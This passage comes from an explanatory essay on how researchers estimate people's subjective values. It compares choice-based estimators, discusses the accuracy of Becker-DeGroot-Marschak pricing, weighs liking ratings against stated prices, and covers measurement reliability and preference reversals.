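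Most individual participants' estimates did not lie on a straight line, especially in the Cavanagh data. Pooled estimates can lie on a straight line even when no individual's do, because upward bends in some people's curves can offset downward bends in others'.

The researchers also compared the three estimation methods on individual participants. They rescaled each person's estimates so that the lowest and highest matched the true payoffs, then measured how far the estimates lay from the straight line between them. In the Shevlin data, each tier spanned eight points, and the median errors were as follows.

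| Tier | Cyclic estimator | Logistic regression | HDDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.72 | 2.73 | 0.63 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 2.51 | 0.48 |
| High | 0.66 | 2.10 | 0.72 |

The cyclic estimator was far more accurate than logistic regression in every tier, with P-values of about 10⁻¹⁰ or smaller. It did about as well as HDDM, the hierarchical method, in the low and high tiers, but worse in the medium tier (P = 0.0002). In the Cavanagh data, it was not significantly better than logistic regression (P = 0.18), and HDDM was better than both.

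Berlinghieri and colleagues explain the difference between the datasets by how often each pair appeared. In the Cavanagh experiment, every pair appeared equally often, so averaging over intermediate options could add little. In the Shevlin experiment, participants saw some pairs many times and others rarely or never, so the cyclic estimator could use intermediate options to compensate for the sparse data. This explanation fits snack experiments, where participants don't have time to choose between every pair of 60 items.

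The stretching step removes the zero and the unit, so the test measures only errors in relative spacing. It can also move an error from one value to others. If the true values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an estimator returns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, only the top value is wrong. Shrinking the estimates to end at 4 gives 0, 0.67, 1.33, 2 and 4, so the error now appears in the three middle values instead. Near-unanimous choices often produce extreme estimates at the ends of the range, so this effect may explain part of logistic regression's poor result.

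### The straight line as both assumption and finding

When Berlinghieri and colleagues compare estimators, they count any departure from the straight line as error, which assumes that the line correctly describes people. They also present the line, and its slight bend in the Shevlin data, as findings about people, which assumes that the estimator is accurate. The reasoning is circular if the same data are used for both purposes.

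A score based on the line can also favour a worse estimator. A procedure that ignored the choices and always returned evenly spaced values would have no error, while a perfect estimator would appear inaccurate if the person's true values were nonlinear. Berlinghieri and colleagues describe the cyclic estimates as more linear than the logistic ones, "i.e., less prone to overfitting", but that inference is correct only if the true values are linear.

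The pooled results are still some evidence that the people and the estimator are both roughly linear. If people valued rewards along a curve and the estimator also distorted values, the two distortions would have to cancel out to produce a straight line. That could happen by chance once, but it is less likely to happen with both probabilities and money, in different people doing different tasks. The results can't rule out a slight bend in each, however.

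For the Shevlin data, the design offers a better answer. Each tier covers only eight points, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a stretch. Imagine a tier that runs from 35 to 43 points and a participant whose values follow the square root. For her, an array worth 39 points lies 51 per cent of the way up the tier instead of 50 per cent. Scoring her against a straight line would add an error of only about 0.1 points, compared with median errors of around 0.5 or more for every method. The straight line is therefore a fair standard within a tier, and the cyclic estimator's advantage over logistic regression doesn't depend on how people value money. (It does depend on participants adding up the squares. Someone who looked only for the most valuable colour would have values that jump about within a tier.)

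For the same reason, straightness within a tier reveals little about the participants. The comparison between tiers is more informative, because with square-root values a point would be worth about a fifth less in a tier 24 points higher. The estimates instead showed that a point was worth more in the higher tier. The Shevlin data can therefore test the estimator within tiers and the participants between tiers, which largely removes the circularity.

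The Cavanagh data do not allow this separation. The probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.8, a range wide enough for uneven weighting of probabilities to produce a visible curve in the estimates. A curve could mean that the participant weights probabilities unevenly, that she learned some characters badly, or that 16 choices per pair were too few to estimate the values accurately. The error score combines all three. It may also favour HDDM, which pulls each person's estimates towards the group's. The group's line was straight, so HDDM would reduce the measured error even where it erased a real difference between people. Berlinghieri and colleagues attribute HDDM's success to its use of more data and of response times, but we cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right.

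Non-satiation alone would have supported a weaker test, which counts how often an estimator puts two options in the wrong order. That test needs no assumption about the spacing between values, but it would miss errors in how much better the estimator rates one option than another. Simulated choosers with deliberately curved values allow a stricter test, because the researcher sets the true values in advance.

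### Choices between two good options

In both datasets, participants chose between two high-value options faster than the fitted model predicted. The drift diffusion model uses only the difference between values, so it predicts equal response times for a choice between characters that win 80 and 70 per cent of the time and a choice between characters that win 30 and 20 per cent of the time. Participants made the first choice faster. Berlinghieri and colleagues mark these "win-win" choices separately in their plots and report that the discrepancy affects response times more than choices.

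This matters for the convex result because the estimator measures value relative to noise. No participant chose between arrays from different tiers, so the data contain three separate scales, like the sweet and salty snacks that nobody compared. The slopes are comparable only if the amount of noise is the same in each tier. If participants concentrated harder on valuable arrays, they would make fewer mistakes, and the estimator would convert the extra consistency into larger differences in value.

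Pirrone and Tsetsos raised this kind of objection to the original study, suggesting that valuable options increase motivation rather than sensitivity to value. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) answer that the two explanations predict the same behaviour. They claim only that the overall function from payoffs to choices is convex, and accept that some step inside it may be concave. In a follow-up with 52 people in which the tiers were always mixed, they report that participants were again faster and more accurate with high-value arrays.

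Their answer is adequate for predicting choices but less helpful to a researcher who wants to know what the arrays are worth to people, because a convex function from payoffs to choices is compatible with value being a linear or even concave function of payoff.

The pattern may also be limited to some experiments. *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (Pirrone, Sala and Evans, 2025) reanalysed 40 datasets, including this one. People generally chose faster when both options were valuable. Accuracy rose in some experiments, including the one with coloured arrays, and fell in others, with no significant effect overall (P = 0.15). Among the 21 datasets on preferences, mostly for food, the average effect on accuracy was close to zero. The convex relationship in the Shevlin data is therefore weak evidence about how people value money in general.

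Pirrone and colleagues also found that when the two options were equally valuable, people still chose faster if both were worth more. Greater sensitivity to differences cannot explain this, because there was no difference to detect. In their simulations, a model with a separate running total for each option and a threshold that falls over time can produce faster choices with either higher or lower accuracy. If people decide in this way, the constant threshold in the cyclic estimator is wrong.

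The size of the resulting error depends on how an estimator uses time. Shevlin and colleagues report that participants spent about 5 per cent less time on high-value trials than on low-value ones. Echenique and colleagues use the ratio of choice margin to mean time. With the same choice shares, this ratio would be about 6 per cent larger for the high-value pairs, so an estimator that relies on it would place a student's favourite snacks slightly too far apart. The cyclic estimator, which has a single threshold, spreads the effect over all the options in a set.

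### From known rewards to personal values

Smith's principle of *parallelism* is that experimental findings should also hold outside the laboratory if other relevant conditions are similar. He compares this to the assumption that the same physical laws apply to distant stars, but he insists that only evidence can show how far a regularity in behaviour extends.

Smith also argues that a critic who calls an experiment unrealistic should say whether the missing feature is part of the theory under test, and whether any data suggest that it makes a difference. The theory behind the cyclic estimator contains nothing about training or about how many qualities an option has. By Smith's reasoning, someone who thinks these things matter is criticising the theory as well as the experiment and needs data, but nobody can collect the decisive data for snacks.

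The indirect evidence in favour is fairly good. Berlinghieri and colleagues point out that choices with objective and subjective values engage the same reward network in the brain, and that many economic models do not distinguish between them. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, 30 people judged whether displays were more blue or more yellow, and made choices based on personal value. Drift diffusion models fit choices and response times well in both tasks. But for the value-based choices, the model used the participants' own valuations as input, so this evidence has the same limit as the fit to the snack data of Zylberberg and colleagues.

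Shevlin and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they used the same design for three kinds of option. Besides the experiment with coloured arrays, they had 44 people choose between snacks and 50 choose between abstract images, after rating how much they liked each one. In all three experiments, compared with medium-value options, people chose faster between high-value options and, according to the fitted models, were more sensitive to differences among them. People therefore behaved much like they did with snacks when choosing between arrays, including in how their behaviour departed from the simplest model.

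A further experiment with lotteries described in numbers did not produce the same effects. Shevlin and colleagues suspect that the effects depend on whether the options are numerical. If so, results from coloured arrays may generalise better to snack choices than to other tasks in which the experimenter sets the payoffs.

*When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* argues that the drift diffusion model is a poor general framework for choices based on value. The model suits problems in which a person is rewarded for being right, such as deciding which of two lights is brighter. When people receive whatever they choose, picking the worse of two excellent options does little harm, and long deliberation wastes time. The model can handle such cases only with special adjustments for each one. This is a serious objection to the model, but it applies to arrays as well as snacks,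 because participants in the Shevlin experiment also received what they chose.

They differ in three other ways. First, the experimenters trained people choosing between arrays by giving them feedback, and Shevlin and colleagues excluded those who still chose no better than chance. Choices between snacks have no objectively correct answer, so when Shevlin and colleagues applied a similar exclusion to the snack experiment, they had to define a correct choice as one that agreed with the person's earlier ratings. This removed five of 49 people. The rule would be unsuitable for validating an estimator against ratings, because it discards some of the people whose choices and reports disagree most.

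The payoffs were also fixed, so an array of six colours was worth the same on the last trial as on the first. A student's liking for chocolate, by contrast, may change during the session.

The third difference is the number of qualities that matter, which is directly relevant to how the estimator works. The arrays differed only in their total points and the characters only in their chance of winning, so any two arrays were as easy to compare as any other two. Snacks differ in taste, size and healthiness, and some pairs are much easier to compare than others. If the student chooses between a chocolate bar and the same bar with one extra square, she takes the larger bar almost every time, although the extra square is worth very little to her. When she chooses between chocolate and crisps, she may switch between them even if one is worth much more to her on average, because her choice depends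 on whether she is thinking about sweetness or salt.

The estimator assumes the same amount of noise in both comparisons, so it would place the two chocolate bars far apart and the chocolate and crisps close together. The experimenter could discover such a mistake with coloured arrays by looking up the points. With snacks, the estimates might match all the student's later choices between the same pairs and still have the distances wrong.

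## Can people's own reports of value serve as the truth?

Without a list of correct values, an experimenter could ask the student what each snack is worth to her, but nobody can check her answer for raisins. The experimenter can check the price she puts on something with an induced value, like the token that the experimenter promises to buy back. In several experiments of this kind, most people did not give the right price.

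### Ratings and prices

A *liking rating* is a score on a scale, such as 0 to 4, where 0 usually means the person neither likes nor dislikes the item. Ratings are quick and easy to understand, but their units are arbitrary and people lose nothing by answering carelessly. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give for an item, and *willingness to accept* is the least they would take to part with one they already have. Both are sums of money, so researchers can use them to compare a snack with goods outside the experiment.

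Stated prices also have drawbacks, several of which appear in Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*. A person may state what a shop would charge instead of what the item is worth to her. A stated price of zero is ambiguous, since she may be indifferent to the item or dislike it.

A buyer who has to pay whatever price she names has a reason to name a low one. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, published in 1964, removes that reason by drawing the price at random. A buyer states the most she would pay. She buys at the random price if it is no higher than her figure, and otherwise keeps her money. A seller states the least she would accept. She sells at the random price if it is at least that high, and otherwise keeps the item.

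Suppose the student holds a card that she can redeem for $2. The table shows what she receives for three stated selling prices and four possible random prices.

| Her stated price | Random price $1.00 | Random price $1.75 | Random price $2.50 | Random price $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $2.00 | $1.75 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.50 |

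Stating $2.00 is never worse than stating any other price. If she asks for less, she may sell the card for under $2, and if she asks for more, she may miss a sale for more than $2. Her stated price affects only whether she sells, not how much she receives, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

She doesn't lose much by exaggerating either, so the procedure gives her only a small incentive to report her exact value. If every price from $0 to $4 is equally likely, asking for $3 costs her 12.5 cents on average, and asking for $2.20 costs her half a cent.

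### A card worth exactly two dollars

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, ran this experiment with students in introductory classes. Each student received a card worth $2, wrote a selling price on the front, then turned the card over and removed a piece of tape to reveal the random price. The top of the price range varied from $4 to $8. Students also answered questions about what they thought they should be paid, then repeated the task with a second card.

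Only 41 of 245 students (17 per cent) came within five cents of $2. On the second try, 76 of 244 (31 per cent) did. Most of the wrong answers were too high, and they tended to be higher when the maximum price was higher.

The card's only evident use was to be exchanged for $2, so Cason and Plott treated its value to the students as known. They concluded that the procedure had failed to measure that value and that the wrong prices were mistakes. A researcher who saw only these prices might instead conclude that the students had grown attached to their cards, or that the price range had changed what the cards were worth to them.

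This reasoning doesn't rule out the view, described in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (Mamadehussene and Sguera, 2023), that the procedure momentarily changes people's preferences. A student might really mind selling for $2.50 when a price of $8 was possible. Still, a simple mistake is the more natural explanation when the card has its value printed on it.

### Did the students think they were in a different auction?

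Cason and Plott suggested that some students had mistaken the procedure for a *first-price auction*, in which a successful seller receives the price she named. Asking for $2, the card's value, would then earn her no profit. If all random prices are equally likely and she is indifferent to risk, her best price is midway between the card's value and the top of the range, which is $3 when the top is $4 and $5 when the top is $8. This confusion would explain why prices were too high and rose with the range, and it matches what some students said they should be paid.

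Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result. Only 7.9 per cent of their participants came within five cents of the right price on the first try, and 13.5 per cent did on the second. They also tested the explanation that people name the wrong price because they think they are in a first-price auction. If so, people should name good prices when they really are in one. Bull and colleagues concluded that this confusion could explain the original prices but not choices in closely related tasks. Participants gave similar answers in both tasks even when they saw the two together, with a warning that the tasks differed. This shows that people missed the difference between the rules, but they may not have understood either set.

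Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, tried to make any such confusion worse by adding to people's memory load. They asked 269 students in Athens to price a card worth €5 while remembering either one letter or six. The random prices went up to €8. Half the students followed the BDM rules and half followed first-price rules, under which the best price was €6.50.

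Among students following the BDM rules with one letter to remember, 15 per cent of the prices were within 20 cents of €5, and only 2 per cent were close to €6.50. With six letters, the figures were 5 and 11 per cent. Drichoutis and Nayga fitted a model of noisy decisions to the prices and found that students with six letters were choosing almost at random, although the increase near €6.50 looks like confusion with a first-price auction. Students who scored well on a reasoning test were largely unaffected by the extra letters.

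They interpret this as evidence against the first-price explanation, but the evidence is weak. A model in which students understood the rules fitted the prices only slightly better than one in which they confused the auctions (log-likelihoods of −1,011.6 and −1,012.4). The two models also make nearly the same predictions when people choose almost at random.

Random choice would also explain why prices rise with the range. Someone who picks any price with equal probability will ask for $2 on average when the maximum is $4, and $4 when the maximum is $8. We cannot tell from the range effect alone which mistake people are making.

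More recent data suggest that people's selling prices are also pulled towards the middle of the range. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the top of the range for a card worth $3. The average selling price was about $2.68 when the top was $4, $3.41 when it was $6, and $5.45 in a wider range. First-price confusion would push prices above $3 in every case, so it cannot explain the average of $2.68. A pull towards the middle can, because the middle of that range is $2.

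Horlick and colleagues planned a follow-up that holds the range at $0 to $12 and gives the card a value of $3, $6 or $9. They predict that people will ask too much for the $3 card and too little for the $9 card. If so, stated prices will understate the differences between items.

### Wrong prices in the right order

*The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* warns that studies may have produced biased selling prices by setting the top of the price range above what any real buyer would pay. But biased prices may still be useful for comparing items. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method*, tested this possibility with 150 participants in Potsdam. Half received a virtual object worth 30 units and half received one worth 60, with random prices from 0 to 100.

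Only 5 per cent of participants with the lower-value object and 13 per cent of those with the higher-value one stated a price that maximised their earnings. The average prices were 54 and 73 units, so people overstated both values but asked more for the object that was worth more. Späth concludes that the procedure suits studies that compare items, even with minimal instructions. Participants who spent longer reading the instructions were more often right. The stakes were very low (60 units were worth 60 euro cents), which may have discouraged careful reading.

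This result is less helpful for checking a value estimator. Each participant priced only one object, so the experiment shows that the averages of two groups were in the right order, but not that any individual would rank several items correctly. The reported difference was also too small, at 19 units when the true difference was 30.

A consistent mistake in the reported values could go unnoticed when they are compared with estimated values. Suppose raisins, pretzels and chocolate are worth $1, $2 and $3 to the student, and she prices them as if she were selling in a first-price auction with a top price of $4. She would ask for $2.50, $3.00 and $3.50. All three prices are wrong under the actual rules, but they lie on a straight line against the true values, so accurate estimates would lie on a straight line against her prices too. If she instead worked out the rules halfway through the list,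 her prices would no longer fit a single line, and a researcher might blame the estimator.

### Buyers and sellers of chocolate

The failure rate depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the task. Späth cites a field experiment in which about 86 per cent of people gave rational answers. In a laboratory experiment at the University of Zurich, 139 students bought or sold a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs. For each price on a list from 0 to 20 francs, they said whether they would trade, and the screen showed what they would receive. About 70 per cent correctly switched their answer between 8 and 9 francs. The list allowed a wider margin of error than the five cents in the original experiment, but allowing 50 cents in the original would have raised its success rate only to 23 per cent.

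The Zurich researchers wanted to know whether confusion explains the common finding that people demand more to give up an item than they would pay to get it. For the card, the average selling price was 9.01 francs and the average buying price was 8.43, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The same students then priced a box of chocolates with the same kind of list. Buyers would pay 4.78 francs on average, while sellers wanted 8.62. The gap remained among the 81 students who had priced the card correctly and worked out all their possible payoffs correctly on the first attempt for both items. In this group, buyers would pay about 4.6 francs and sellers wanted about 7.6.

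*The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) also reports a failed replication of an experiment by Plott and Zeiler, who had suggested that misconceptions cause the gap. Neither result contradicts the main finding about the $2 card, since 30 per cent of the Zurich students still mispriced a card of known value. But misunderstanding cannot fully explain the gap.

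This makes it hard to use prices as the truth. The researchers assigned buyers and sellers by session, so the two groups should have liked chocolate about equally. Yet even among students who understood the task, the sellers' price was more than 60 per cent higher than the buyers'. Owning the chocolates may have made them worth more, in which case both prices could be accurate. Or one or both of the questions may have distorted the answers. An estimator that works from choices between snacks would have to be compared with one of the two prices, and the experiment doesn't show which.

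### Do ratings predict choices better than prices?

Researchers who cannot check reports against a known value often check them against later choices. Hascher and colleagues compared three kinds of report in this way. Participants first valued snacks on a scale from 0 to 4, then chose between pairs of the same snacks. The scale looked the same to everyone, but its meaning depended on the group:

- One group gave ordinary liking ratings, with no reward for accuracy.
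- Another gave liking ratings knowing that they might receive the higher-rated of two randomly chosen snacks.
- The last group stated how many dollars they would pay, under the BDM procedure.

The laboratory experiment used 144 snacks and 300 choices per person, with about 60 people in each group. Participants had agreed not to eat for three hours beforehand. A second experiment was online and used 80 snacks and 200 choices per person, with 65 to 72 people in each group. The table shows how often people chose the snack they had valued more highly.

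| Report | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rating without a reward | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Liking rating with a reward | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| Willingness to pay | 71.8% | 71.3% |

Stated prices were the worst predictor in both experiments, although the difference was clear only in the laboratory. Rewarding people for accurate ratings did not help. Lack of effort probably does not explain why prices predicted poorly, because people took longer to state a price than to give a rating.

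Hascher and colleagues think the main reason is that people used less of the scale when stating prices. In the laboratory, the variance of a person's prices was about a third that of their ratings. When values lie close together, a little inconsistency can reverse their order. Leaving out pairs whose values were within 0.5 of each other reduced the gap between unrewarded ratings and prices from 6.6 percentage points to 2.5. The explanation fits the online experiment much less well, because the same step left the gap there almost unchanged, at 2.3 points before and 2.5 after.

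Hascher and colleagues suggest that ratings measure the order of a person's preferences, while prices measure amounts. If so, the same property that helps ratings predict choices may make them a poor standard for distances between values. Suppose the student likes twenty snacks almost equally and loves one. If she spreads her ratings over the whole scale, they will show the order of the snacks more clearly than nearly identical prices would, but they will exaggerate the differences among the twenty. An accurate estimator would place those twenty close together, so plotting its estimates against her ratings would give a curve rather than a straight line.

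It is also somewhat circular to choose a report because it predicts choices and then use it to test values inferred from choices. This selection would favour a report distorted in the same way as the choices, for example by bright packaging.

### From cards to snacks and films

A student pricing a $2 card already knows its value and only has to turn it into a stated price, but to price a snack she also has to work out how much she wants it. If people misprice the card, a researcher has good reason to distrust the snack prices they give under the same instructions. Correct card prices rule out one source of error, but they don't show how well people judge their own liking for raisins.

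Späth recommends using objects of known value to check whether participants understand the procedure. This is sensible, but excluding everyone who fails would change the sample. In the Zurich experiment, the students who passed every check tended to score higher on a reasoning test, and their tastes may differ from those of the students who failed.

A more ambitious use would be to correct the snack prices. In the Potsdam data, the straight line through the two averages is

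stated price = 35.4 + 0.63 × true value

so a researcher might convert a stated price of 64 into a true value of about 45. But this works only if people make the same errors with snacks as with cards, and the Zurich students did not. Buyers and sellers nearly agreed about the card and then differed widely about the chocolates, so no correction based on the card could have brought their chocolate prices together.

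For real items, researchers can also compare the prices people state with their choices between the item and cash. De Meza and Reyniers (2013) found in *Debiasing the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak valuation mechanism* that BDM prices underpredicted how many people would take the cash. The mismatch was larger among people who disliked risk, and a reworded procedure reduced it. Without a known value, agreement between stated prices and cash choices shows only that the two methods give similar results.

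Liking ratings are harder still to test against a known value, because no particular rating is correct for a $2 card. An experimenter could ask for ratings of cards worth $1, $2 and $3 and check whether the ratings were evenly spaced, but uneven spacing might reflect how the person values money.

Films add a further difficulty because people usually rate them after watching. A BDM price for a cinema ticket would measure how much someone wants to see a film, whereas her star rating reflects how much she remembers enjoying it. Even if she priced every card and ticket correctly, she could still misremember how much she enjoyed the film.

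## How far apart would noise alone push choices and reports?

The student may rate raisins differently today and tomorrow, and if she repeats a set of choices, the values estimated from them will shift a little too. Two noisy measures of the same value differ even when neither is biased. Before attributing a mismatch to the estimator or the reports, a researcher needs to know how large a mismatch random error alone would produce.

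### Reliability and attenuation

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance that is not random error. If a student's ratings of sixty snacks have a variance of 1, and random error contributes 0.4 of it, their reliability is 0.6. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how unreliability weakens, or *attenuates*, the correlation between two measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

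Independent errors increase the variance of each measure but do not change the covariance between them. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the errors enlarge only the denominator.

Suppose the values estimated from a student's choices have a reliability of 0.6 and her ratings have a reliability of 0.5. Even if the true values behind them agree perfectly, the expected correlation is √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. Random error accounts for the whole shortfall from 1, but a researcher who saw 0.55 might conclude that the ratings miss much of what drives her choices. If the observed correlation is 0.40, dividing it by 0.55 gives a corrected correlation of 0.73, so random error explains most of the shortfall but not all of it.

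Reliability also depends on which items the person judges. If the student likes all sixty snacks about equally, the true differences are small and the same amount of error makes up a larger share of the variance. A reliability measured on a varied set of snacks would overstate the reliability for a set of similar chocolate bars.

Correlation is also a poor way to detect the curve that worried Berlinghieri and colleagues. The earlier estimates of 1, 4 and 9 correlate at 0.99 with ratings of 1, 2 and 3, even though the points lie on a curve. A researcher can use attenuation to work out how much scatter to expect around a line, but still has to look at the shape of the plot.

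### Measuring everything twice

Repeating a measurement is the usual way to find its reliability. If the true values have not changed and the errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, the correlation between the first and second measurements equals the reliability.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, applied this idea to the Caltech Cohort Study, which repeatedly surveys students at Caltech and pays them according to their answers. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for measurement error. They warn that ignoring such error may lead researchers across a field to announce "new" phenomena. For example, two questions about the same trait may correlate so weakly that they seem to measure different traits. Similarly, if a researcher controls for a noisy measure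 of people's attitude to risk, some of that attitude's influence remains in the data, and the researcher may attribute it to something else.

Their correction, called obviously related instrumental variables, uses repeated measurements to correct for random error. In a study of whether liking for a snack predicts how much of it people buy, the ordinary regression slope is the covariance of ratings and purchases divided by the variance of the ratings. Random error inflates that variance. Replacing it with the covariance between a first and a second set of ratings removes the inflation, because independent errors contribute nothing to that covariance. The method does this with each set of ratings in turn and combines the results.

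In *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?*, Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu (2021) collected 16 datasets covering four risk tasks, in which people completed the same task twice in one session. In one task, people choose ten times between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from one in ten to certainty, and the number of safer choices measures risk aversion. Random error made up about half of the variance in all four tasks. Two such tasks would therefore correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same attitude.

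Perez and colleagues then simulated studies with this much error. The error attenuated the regression slope to about half its true value, whatever the sample size. Studies with 100 or 200 people also often failed to detect a real effect. The correction with repeated measurements removed almost all of the attenuation, but the corrected estimates varied more from sample to sample, so small studies could still miss the effect. This problem mostly disappeared with 500 people.

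Corrected correlations are similarly unstable. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.60 corrects to 1.10, but a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Sampling error, a reliability estimate that is too low, or an error that the two measures share can cause this.

The interval between measurements also matters. Perez and colleagues used only repetitions from the same session so that real changes in preference would not count as error. They note that Gillen and colleagues repeated measurements after six months, and that other studies find weaker correlations after longer intervals. But after a short interval, a student may remember her first rating and repeat it, and any mistake in that rating will then look like part of her stable preference.

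Reliabilities from risk tasks describe differences between people, so a researcher cannot simply apply them to differences between one person's snacks. They do give a sense of scale, however. Treat a stated price difference and a choice as two noisy readings of the same difference in value. If both readings follow normal distributions centred on zero, across pairs drawn at random, and correlate at r, they favour the same snack in this share of pairs:

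agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the true values agree perfectly and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, r is 0.5 and the readings agree in two-thirds of pairs. Two measures of the same values could therefore produce the 64 per cent agreement in the snack data that Zylberberg and colleagues re-examined, if both were about as noisy as the risk tasks. Checking whether they were that noisy would require repeated measurements of the snacks.

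### Errors that repetition does not remove

Engineers have a similar problem when they build programs that estimate the quality of audio and video. They compare the estimates with the average of many people's ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, ask how well a perfect program, one that knew the true quality of every file, would correlate with those averages. The answer is

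highest expected correlation = √[V / (V + v/n)]

Here V is the variance of true quality across the files, v is the average variance of individual ratings of a file, and n is the number of people who rate each file. If V and v are both 1, the limit is 0.71 with one rating per file, 0.89 with four and 0.97 with sixteen. The limit follows from Spearman's formula when the true correlation is 1 and the estimator is perfectly reliable.

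The formula assumes that the average rating would approach the true quality if enough people rated the file. Individual raters can be biased, as long as their biases average to zero. Pieper and Voran consider this assumption the foundation of all such tests, and it is plausible when many people rate the same video. But only the student can report how much she likes raisins. If she consistently rates salty snacks too low, averaging a hundred of her ratings will reduce the noise, but the result will still be too low.

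Noise alone biases average ratings at the ends of the scale. A student whose liking for chocolate is exactly 5 out of 5 can only err downwards, so any variation in her ratings pulls her average below 5. Pieper and Voran point out that ratings at the ends of the scale can be right on average only if they do not vary there. If they do vary, a plot of perfectly accurate estimates against average ratings will bend near the ends. A curve may therefore come from noise on a limited scale, even if nothing else distorts how the student reports her liking.

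Spearman's correction does not remove errors that choices and ratings share. Suppose true liking contributes 1 unit of variance to each measure, bright packaging contributes 0.5 and random error contributes 1. The packaging raises the scores of the same snacks every time, so its effect counts as reliable variance. The reliability of each measure is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and the correlation between the two measures is also 0.6. The corrected correlation is therefore 1.0, but even without random error, each measure would correlate with true liking at only 0.82.

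### When people choose one lottery and price the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had people choose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize, and later state a price for each bet separately. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other. This mismatch between choices and prices, called a *preference reversal*, seemed too lopsided to be random error, and researchers have argued about it for more than fifty years.

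The three experiments varied whether people stated buying or selling prices and whether they played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lost money on average.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for its other features. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the amount they could win affects prices more than choices.

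Random error would also produce reversals, but it seems natural to expect about as many in each direction. Imagine that 100 people choose and price the same two bets:

| | Prices the safer bet higher | Prices the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the safer bet | 20 | 40 |
| Chooses the riskier bet | 10 | 30 |

Forty people reverse in the expected direction and ten in the other, a difference of 30. Sixty people choose the safer bet but only 30 price it higher, which is also a difference of 30. These two differences are always equal, so a surplus of reversals in the expected direction means that people appear more averse to risk when they choose than when they set prices.

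Psychologists have usually read this as evidence that people construct preferences in response to the question, a view Slovic later defended. Economists have found similar gaps with price lists like those in the Zurich experiment. They tend to conclude that people do have preferences, but that choices, prices or both measure them poorly. Some treat the single choice as the "gold standard" and attribute the gap to the list. Both readings assume that if preferences were stable and measured well, the share of people who choose the safer option would equal the share who value it more highly.

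### Why stable preferences can give unequal shares

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption is generally wrong. In its model, a person has one true value for a lottery, which is the sure sum she would find equally attractive. When she states a value, she reports the true value plus random error. When she chooses between the lottery and a sure sum, she takes the sure sum if it exceeds the true value plus a separate random error. The two errors can differ in size.

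Suppose a lottery is worth $12 to the student. The errors in her choices have a standard deviation of $4, and the errors in her stated values have a standard deviation of $2. With normally distributed errors, the model gives these probabilities:

| Sure sum offered | She chooses the sure sum | She values the lottery below the sure sum |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 31% | 16% |
| $12 | 50% | 50% |
| $14 | 69% | 84% |

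Her preference is the same in every cell, but she seems more risk-averse when choosing at $10 and when stating values at $14. The noisier measure is always closer to 50 per cent, because pure noise is equivalent to a coin toss. The two probabilities match only when the experimenter offers exactly what the lottery is worth to her.

Stability still restricts what can happen if errors are symmetrical, meaning that an error of a given size is as likely to be upwards as downwards. If she truly prefers the sure sum, both probabilities must be at least 50 per cent, and if she prefers the lottery, neither can be above 50 per cent. Without symmetry, this rule no longer holds. If she stated $15 four times in five and zero the fifth time, her stated values would average the correct $12 but fall below $14 only a fifth of the time, even though she truly prefers a sure $14 to the lottery.

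Experiments usually report shares of a group, and a group can break the rule even when nobody in it does. For example, everyone in a group might have a stable preference and make symmetrical errors. Half prefer the sure sum and always choose it, but state values at random. The other half prefer the lottery and always value it correctly, but choose at random. Across the whole group, 75 per cent choose the sure sum, but only 25 per cent state values that favour it.

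O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore work out an *attainable region*, which contains every combination of the two shares that stable preferences could produce under a given set of assumptions. If the only assumption is that errors are symmetrical, the shares can differ by up to 50 percentage points, and the region covers three-quarters of all possible combinations. If errors are also unrelated to people's preferences, which was not true in the divided group, the region covers two-thirds. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average, the rule for individuals applies to the group, so both shares must lie on the same side of 50 per cent and the region covers half of all combinations.

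### What 747 experiments look like under this test

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied the test to 323 earlier experiments, nearly all from studies of preference reversals, and to 424 experiments from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues. The recent studies had collected choices and stated values from the same people for other purposes. People appeared more averse to risk when choosing than when stating values in 72 per cent of the earlier experiments and 80 per cent of the newer ones, in line with the accepted view.

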